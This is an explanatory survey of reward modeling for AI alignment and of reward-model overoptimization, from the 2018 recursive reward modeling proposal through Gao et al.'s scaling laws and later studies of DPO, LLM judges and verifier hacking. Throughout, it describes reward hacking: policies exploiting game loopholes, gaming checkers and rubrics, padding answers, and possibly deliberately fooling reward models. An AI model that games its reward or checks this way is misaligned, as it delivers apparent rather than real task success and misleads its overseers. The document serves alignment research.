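# Reward-model overoptimization and partial observability as tests of the reward modeling approach to AI alignment

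## What does reward modeling propose, and what does it assume about the evaluator?

Reward modeling trains an AI system for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. People judge examples of the system's behavior, a second model learns from those judgments to score behavior as they would, and training pushes the system toward high-scoring behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success, works this way. In 2018 a group based mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed reward modeling as a general approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. For work that people cannot judge alone, the group added a recursive form, in which AI systems trained earlier help people judge later ones.

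Reward modeling addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no such number, and hand-written substitutes can go badly wrong. Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, gave an example in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). OpenAI had trained a program to race a boat and rewarded it for points, which it earned by passing over buoys along the course. The boat ended up circling in a small lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, without finishing the race.

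The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. For a chatbot, the actions are possible responses, and what has happened so far is the conversation. The *evaluator* judges the policy's behavior and can be a person, a person with AI help, or a model standing in for a person. The *reward model* learns from those judgments, and its score is a *proxy reward*. *True reward* is how good the behavior is by the standard that training should serve. Experimenters can rarely observe true reward directly, so they often use a fixed model or an automatic check instead and call the result *gold reward*.

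### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give consistent scores, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. The policy continued to act and learn from the reward model's scores while the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. Because the reward model could score everything the policy did, people had to judge less than 1% of it. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function.

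To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Suppose the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1. The formula then gives a probability of about 73% that the evaluator picks the first clip. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks the first clip and 1.31 if the evaluator picks the second. The larger penalty changes the model's parameters more, in a direction that narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. Over thousands of comparisons, training fits the model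 to give higher scores to behavior that evaluators tend to choose. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings is used in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Lambert (2025) makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in a textbook derivation for language models that compares two responses to one prompt instead of two clips. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward model fitted to comparisons can rank behavior without determining when behavior becomes acceptable.

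The formula assumes that each of the evaluator's choices is a noisy reading of one underlying quantity, and that mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated evaluators, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%.

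They also had to consider what the evaluator can see. The standard reward for their robot tasks includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque, so they removed the penalty. That was reasonable for an experiment about learning from preferences, and it meant that the robots' true reward did not depend on torque. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), gave contractors the same instruction to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

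### Optimizing against the learned reward

Lambert describes RLHF for language models as starting from a model that already follows instructions. Developers collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then samples new responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process in which developers also train models to imitate good answers and run reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers rely mainly on learned rewards where no such check exists, as with tone, style and readers' subtler preferences.

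Because the score is a proxy, the usual objective does not maximize it alone. *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, a paper on training algorithms, writes the objective in its standard form (*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025)):

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

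The distance in that term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's behavior has changed, whether for better or worse. For each response, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. If the starting policy chose between two responses with equal probability and the trained policy chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the trained policy always chooses the first, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If it always gives a response that the starting policy gave once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

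*Best-of-n* sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no further training of the policy. The policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Choosing among a thousand responses applies much more optimization pressure than choosing among four. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Overoptimization* here means optimizing a proxy past the point where true reward begins to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses a KL budget to measure optimization effort.

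### The 2018 proposal

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask whether the method from the Atari and robot experiments could solve the alignment problem on its own. They define the problem for one AI system and one user, where a solution is a policy that behaves in accordance with the user's intentions. They set aside whose intentions should count and how to combine different people's wishes, which they consider important but separate questions.

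Reward modeling separates what the system should achieve from how it achieves it. The reward model learns the first from the evaluator, and reinforcement learning finds the second, so the policy can discover methods the evaluator would never have thought of. One example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. A system that only imitates people has little chance of producing such a move. The evaluator also has only to judge the result, without working out which of many earlier actions led to it. When a trained system misbehaves, researchers can check separately whether the reward model scored the behavior wrongly or the policy failed to optimize a sound reward.

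AI safety researchers had catalogued many ways a system's incentives can depart from its designers' wishes, such as resisting shutdown, causing needless side effects, or cheating when no supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues hoped to address all of these problems at once by learning a reward function that penalizes them.

They offer a short argument that such a reward function exists. A *history* is the full record of what a system did and observed. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended and avoids every problem in the catalogue. Every few steps, the reward function gives a positive reward if the history so far belongs to $H$, and zero otherwise. If some policy can keep its history in $H$ whatever the environment does, then any optimal policy for this reward does so with probability 1, and its behavior is aligned. So the limits of what rewards can express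 do not rule out aligned behavior.

The argument gives no method for finding the reward function, as the paper acknowledges. In practice, the reward model must be able to represent the function, learn it from a feasible amount of data, and generalize correctly to new cases, and the policy trained against it must be close enough to optimal. The proposal relies on two assumptions to meet these requirements.

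The first assumption is that a model can learn the user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. Leike and colleagues support it by analogy. Most people learn what others want even though the concepts involved are fuzzy, and machine learning has handled fuzzy concepts well when given enough labeled examples. Image classifiers, for example, learned to distinguish cats from dogs, although no one can define the visual difference. They acknowledge that learned models do poorly on inputs unlike their training data and that small adversarial changes to an input can fool them. They consider these problems relevant to the assumption but do not think they contradict it. They do not specify how much accuracy would be "sufficient".

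The second assumption is that, for many tasks worth solving, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. In the 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike called this the central claim of reward modeling. "Easier" could mean less labor or fewer insights, and the 2018 paper also gives it a more formal reading from the theory of computation. For example, known methods can need exponential time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P does not equal NP).

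Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for bare yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to judge as to produce. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

Together, these assumptions require the evaluator's judgments to reflect what the user actually intends, because the reward model learns the user's intentions from those judgments. The evaluator must also be able to correctly judge outcomes that he or she could not have produced.

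### Judging what people cannot judge alone

For some tasks, an unaided person cannot meet the second demand. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, the layout of a corporate network, the internal activations of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects may take years to show. They propose recursive reward modeling for such tasks.

The procedure starts with a policy $A_1$, trained by ordinary reward modeling on a task that the evaluator can judge alone. The evaluator then uses $A_1$ to help judge the work of a more capable policy, $A_2$. These assisted judgments are used to train a reward model, which is in turn used to train $A_2$. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps the evaluator judge $A_k$. It might summarize a large body of data, supply missing background, interpret what is going on inside $A_k$, or answer a smaller question that is part of the evaluation.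 The scheme can scale only if helping to judge a policy's work is a simpler and narrower task than doing that work.

One of the paper's examples is writing a fantasy novel. A person would have to read the whole book to score a single attempt, and training needs a great many attempts. So assistants summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and requires writing far less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it. The assistants also learn their jobs by reward modeling. The person then judges the novel from their reports.

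In the 2019 interview, Leike explained the order of work using the example of a computer chip. Even an expert could not take in the complete design, but would know what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how hot it runs. Each of these becomes a task for an assistant, and if the assistant's report is itself too hard to judge, the expert breaks that judgment down in turn. The division continues until a person can judge each task directly. Training then starts with these smallest tasks and works back up to the original one. Finally, a single reward model learns to predict the judgment of the whole tree of people and assistants, so that nobody has to consult the tree about every action. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that all of this was then "only in the idea stage". A good test was hard to find because it required a task too difficult for people to judge yet easy enough for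 the AI systems of 2019. Experiments on assisted evaluation came later.

How far could recursion reach? Leike and colleagues answer with an analogy from logic, which they take from earlier work on AI debate. In plain reward modeling, the policy proposes a behavior $x$ and the evaluator decides whether it is good. This resembles settling a statement of the form $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ that passes the test $\varphi$". With one assistant, the form becomes

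$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y),$$

Suppose $A_2$ proposes a plan $x$, and $A_1$ looks for its most serious flaw $y$. The evaluator applies a test $\varphi$ to decide only whether the plan survives that flaw. If $A_1$ has found the worst flaw and the plan survives it, the plan survives every lesser flaw too, so this one judgment establishes that "there is an $x$ that passes for all $y$". Each further level of recursion adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Since mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of such alternations, the paper suggests that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general space of tasks. The analogy is loose because it assumes that $\varphi$ is exact and that each policy has found the best possible move, and training guarantees neither.

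The argument that the whole chain is safe resembles a proof by induction. In the base case, the evaluator can judge the first task without help, so reward modeling yields an aligned $A_1$. For the inductive step, suppose $A_{k-1}$ is aligned. Its honest help then makes the evaluator accurate enough to judge $A_k$, so reward modeling yields an aligned $A_k$. If both steps hold, every policy in the chain is aligned, no matter how far its work exceeds what a person could judge without help.

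Each inductive step here may lose some accuracy, whereas an inductive step in mathematics preserves truth. Leike and colleagues therefore add the condition that accumulated errors stay within bounds, and they list whether this condition holds as an important open question.

A toy calculation shows how much the evaluator's error rate depends on how errors pass from one level to the next. Suppose the rate is 2% at the first level, and each later level adds 2 percentage points to whatever error it inherits from the level below. If each level inherits half of the error below it, the rate never passes 4%. If it inherits all of it, the rate reaches 20% at the tenth level. If the error grows by half each time it is passed up, the rate is above 60% by the seventh level. The paper proposes ways to get closer to the first case, such as using several assistants instead of one, or training assistants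 to look for mistakes and counteract them. A year later, Leike said that little work had gone into the question so far.

### What the authors left open

Leike and colleagues offered a research direction with no guarantee of success, and warned readers against treating their paper as a plan that would deliver alignment if carried out. They wanted to identify the questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales.

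Recursion requires an exhaustive list of things to check. In the novel example, if no assistant checks whether the plot copies an existing book, the reports will not mention copying, the reward will not depend on it, and training may make the policy copy more or less. The hope was that recursion could also produce the list, with one policy proposing how to break down the evaluation and another pointing out what the proposal omits. Leike regarded that as a matter for the far future. Until then, he expected human experts to supply the breakdowns, and he guessed that three to five levels would be enough for many tasks.

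Reward modeling itself, with or without recursion, faced five challenges in the paper's account, any of which might prevent it from scaling:

- **Amount of feedback.** With unlimited data even a lookup table could hold the right reward function. Real budgets are finite, so everything depends on how well the reward model generalizes.
- **Feedback distribution.** The reward model must score situations that the policy has never visited, and learned models are often unreliable outside the range of their training data.
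- **Reward hacking.** The policy may find loopholes that bring more reward than anyone intended.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, such as an email that a personal assistant should never send, and the system must learn to avoid them without trying them.
- **The reward-result gap.** Even with a correct reward function, the policy may fail to learn the behavior that the function favors.

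Reward hacking comes in two forms. In *reward tampering*, the policy interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance with the stored feedback or the code. The game Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, so a policy could in theory use it to raise its own score. In *reward gaming*, the process works as built, but the reward function gives a high score to behavior nobody wants. Better reward models would prevent reward gaming in principle. The paper calls the question of whether they can do so in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In response to that worry, it cites a few cases in which policies learned well from learned rewards, in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated motor control.

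They also included a figure showing the failure, taken from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. The experiments covered nine games, and the policies began by imitating an expert player. In most runs the evaluator was a program that compared two 25-step clips, each a little under two seconds of play, and preferred the one that scored higher in the game. In the normal procedure, the evaluator made up to 6,800 comparisons over the course of training, so the reward model and the policy developed together.

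To test the quality of the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This did not go significantly better than the original training in any game, even though the new policy had a fully trained reward model from its first step, and it went much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plots for these three games, which show one training run each, the return according to the frozen reward model climbs during training while the return according to the game's own score collapses.

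Leike explained the loophole in Hero to the Future of Life Institute. In the game, players earn points for shooting spiders with a laser. The policy learned to stand very close to a spider, start firing, and turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model gave it a reward as if a hit were about to happen. Because the spider survived, the policy could repeat this over and over.

Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in 2017 when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to rallies that repeated endlessly. They reasoned that a policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behavior captures only part of the true reward.

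Both groups remedied this by collecting feedback throughout training. Once the policy uses an exploit often, it appears in the clips, the evaluator marks it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower. With this method, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance but no lasting reward hacking, and they concluded that it effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari. The remedy works only if the evaluator recognizes the exploit, and in most of these runs the evaluator was a program that read the true score. Human contractors did about as well as the program in most of the games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to encourage promising moves and so taught the reward model something other than the goal of the game.

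## What happens to true reward as a policy is optimized against a reward model?

In many experiments, true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Ibarz and colleagues saw the fall in three Atari games, with one training run for each. Those runs could not show how much a policy can be optimized before true reward starts to fall, or whether a better reward model allows more optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured both for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much of the later work builds on their curves.

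Lambert distinguishes this decline from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy really does get better at earning a high score, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

Researchers at Anthropic had seen signs of overoptimization earlier in 2022. According to Lambert, they split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so this test could not reveal errors they shared.

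### A reward model in place of people

Measuring true reward would have taken a huge number of human judgments, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. OpenAI had trained this model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system.

The gold model labeled pairs of responses to the same prompt, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models and kept another 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

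The policies were versions of OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, and had already learned to imitate human-written answers. Most had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers used either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to optimize a policy against one proxy, and they tracked the policy's gold reward as they did so. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

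One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single sample, the policy gave a rambling answer about mussels. Among 10 samples, the proxy scored the correct answer, "A sponge", highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100 samples, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered gold reward to −0.34. Gold reward jumps up and down like this for a single prompt as $n$ grows, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

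### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to put both methods on one scale. For best-of-n, a formula gives it directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing among 4 responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives 10.0. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had to estimate the divergence during training.

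KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of how far the policy has moved. Gold reward then followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to the data, with separate values for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain shrinks as the distance grows.

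The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, $R = \alpha d - \beta d^2$ has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

where gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, gold reward is back at the starting policy's level.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak lies at

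$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Gold reward at the peak is $\beta d$. It returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL divergence. The decline is slower than for best-of-n because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$.

Some invented coefficients show the difference. Take $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning:

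| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 responses. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 responses, a quarter of the gain is gone. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 at 20 nats, and the entire gain is gone by 148 nats.

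Both formulas are fits to data, with no theory behind their exact shape. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes that problem, but Gao and colleagues found that the new formula predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

Predicting new data is a stronger test of a formula than fitting the data used to choose it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it extrapolated well when they later ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the later part, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy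 score, which seemed to grow roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergence.

### What changes the peak and what does not

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the proxy's size. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ move the peak a lot because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the true reward there from 0.90 to 1.07. More comparisons also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit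 law for the amount of data.

The 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. In these experiments, the accuracy needed depended on how strongly the policy was optimized against the reward model. A proxy that was a good guide to true reward at 4 nats could be a bad one at 16.

Making the policy larger had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The researchers note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

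The usual safeguard, a KL penalty in the training objective, did not improve the curve either. Gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it affected gold reward much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert's textbook says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. The direct measurement supports the early-stopping view, at least for the one combination of policy and reward model size tested.

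KL divergence was a poor way to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy produces, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

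A policy can also increase its KL divergence through changes unrelated to quality. Suppose a policy learns to open every response with a greeting that the starting policy used once in a thousand times. That alone adds 6.9 nats, more than choosing the best of 1,000 responses, and may leave the quality unchanged. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. We therefore can't infer what divergence is safe for reinforcement learning from what is safe for best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold reward, and later reached a higher peak.

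### What a gold model leaves out

In this setup, the gold model's score is the true reward by definition. In the riddle, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In real training, error also comes from the difference between the labels people give and what they actually want. For example, a labeler may choose a response that only appears to match their intent. The experiment cannot detect any damage from such errors. Gao and colleagues point to recursive reward modeling as a way to reduce them, but note that it has theoretical limitations of its own.

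The experiments also don't capture deliberate manipulation, since the researchers thought their policies were too weak to work out how to fool the reward model and then do it. They thought future systems might manage this and the formulas might then no longer hold, so they advised caution in extrapolating from the formulas.

The remaining limits were easier for others to test. All the main results came from one set of prompts and one family of models, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves in a web-based question-answering task. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so the proxies may have resembled the gold model more than a reward model resembles a person.

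Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with different models. Their gold model, AlpacaRM, was trained on human preferences, and their proxies had only 44 million parameters. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Gold reward again rose and then fell in some runs. In other cases, the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, and the starting policy was the best choice.

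### Training without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the fact that the standard objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, has an exact solution. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the formulas for gold reward.) The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each response a probability proportional to

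$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the logarithms in place of the scores and fits the policy itself to the evaluator's choices. No separate score exists for the policy to chase, so it was unclear whether overoptimization would still occur.

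In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, policies often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse.

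The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and it showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever-larger one. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for the tendency of DPO-trained models to write longer and longer answers, but the decline remained.

They then fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and it had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The rise and fall therefore carried over to these methods, but the results do not favor the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in $d$.

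### Language models as judges

For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, developers now often replace the learned reward model with a general-purpose language model that grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy this way in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, graded the responses during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

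On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gap between the judges does not show how much quality was lost, since one may be stricter than the other. But a constant difference in strictness cannot explain why the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. They looked for other signs of decline and found that the policy's answers had become more repetitive and template-like.

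*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models as a stand-in for truth, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. On medical and science questions, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders. Human graders agree with one another about as often, so the panel can stand in for one more human grader.

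### Comparing the proxy with known answers

Mathematics problems provide a firmer standard because their answers are known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a program compared each final answer with the correct one. It rejected about 14% of correct answers because of their unexpected format, so the researchers had a small language model recheck the answers it rejected. The trained policy averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests when an off-the-shelf model did the rechecking, compared with 55.0% when the program worked alone.

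They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. It improved on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained against it peaked at only 55.6%. The policy had found patterns that the new checker wrongly accepted, and the training reward diverged from an "oracle" reward supplied by GPT-4o. In this case the oracle reward was close to the true reward. GPT-4o had the correct answer to compare with, and its verdicts matched people's almost perfectly on 1,000 examples.

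*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a similar split in a run where a model learned to answer questions by searching. The reward added up points for searching often, for citations that looked well grounded, for correct formatting, and for correct answers. Reward and accuracy rose together early on, but they diverged at step 1302 and did not converge again. The model could earn most of the points without finding the right answer, which was harder.

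In a more extreme case, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for surface features (number of citations, amount of legal jargon and length). This proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed near zero throughout.

Despite that flat line, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%, because the model mostly stopped giving an answer and no answer counts as zero. The share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90% to 11%. The length limit may be part of the cause. The instructions put the answer at the end, responses could not exceed 256 tokens, and the reward for length pushed them up to that limit. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out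 of tokens first. The result also comes from a single run, with a hand-made score that no one would expect to track correctness. It shows how far a policy can go in optimizing a bad proxy, but it is weak evidence about learned reward models.

The most exact test uses a task where a computer can calculate the true reward of every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), the policy explains the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool in use. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can check them all and find exactly which features decided each case. True reward measures how well the features named in the policy's explanation match the deciding features, with a penalty for naming irrelevant ones.

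One proxy checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The policy drifted toward naming nearly every feature, which always passes that check. Late in training, it cited eight features in one example where three decided the case. After 150 training steps, the proxy score was 0.940, but true reward had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward for the same number of steps raised true reward to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, so the proxy did more harm than the drop alone shows.

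Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times on a second implementation. The flawed proxy did worse than the exact reward every time, by a clear margin in seven cases. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Five attempts to explain the difference in size failed.

### When true reward does not fall

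Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every response. This proxy ranks responses exactly as true reward does, so best-of-n picks the same response whether it uses the proxy or true reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested less artificial proxies. When the proxy used an outdated set of access rules with one rule missing, true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about as high as with the exact reward. Using a language model as the judge worked equally well in the one run they tried. Random errors at a rate of 5% per feature did little harm. At 30%, true reward fell to 0.641, but there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the proxy.

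Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. The legal-reasoning run resembles the last, since accuracy on a small held-out set had already dropped to 33% by step 45 of 476. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed among the responses it scores highest.

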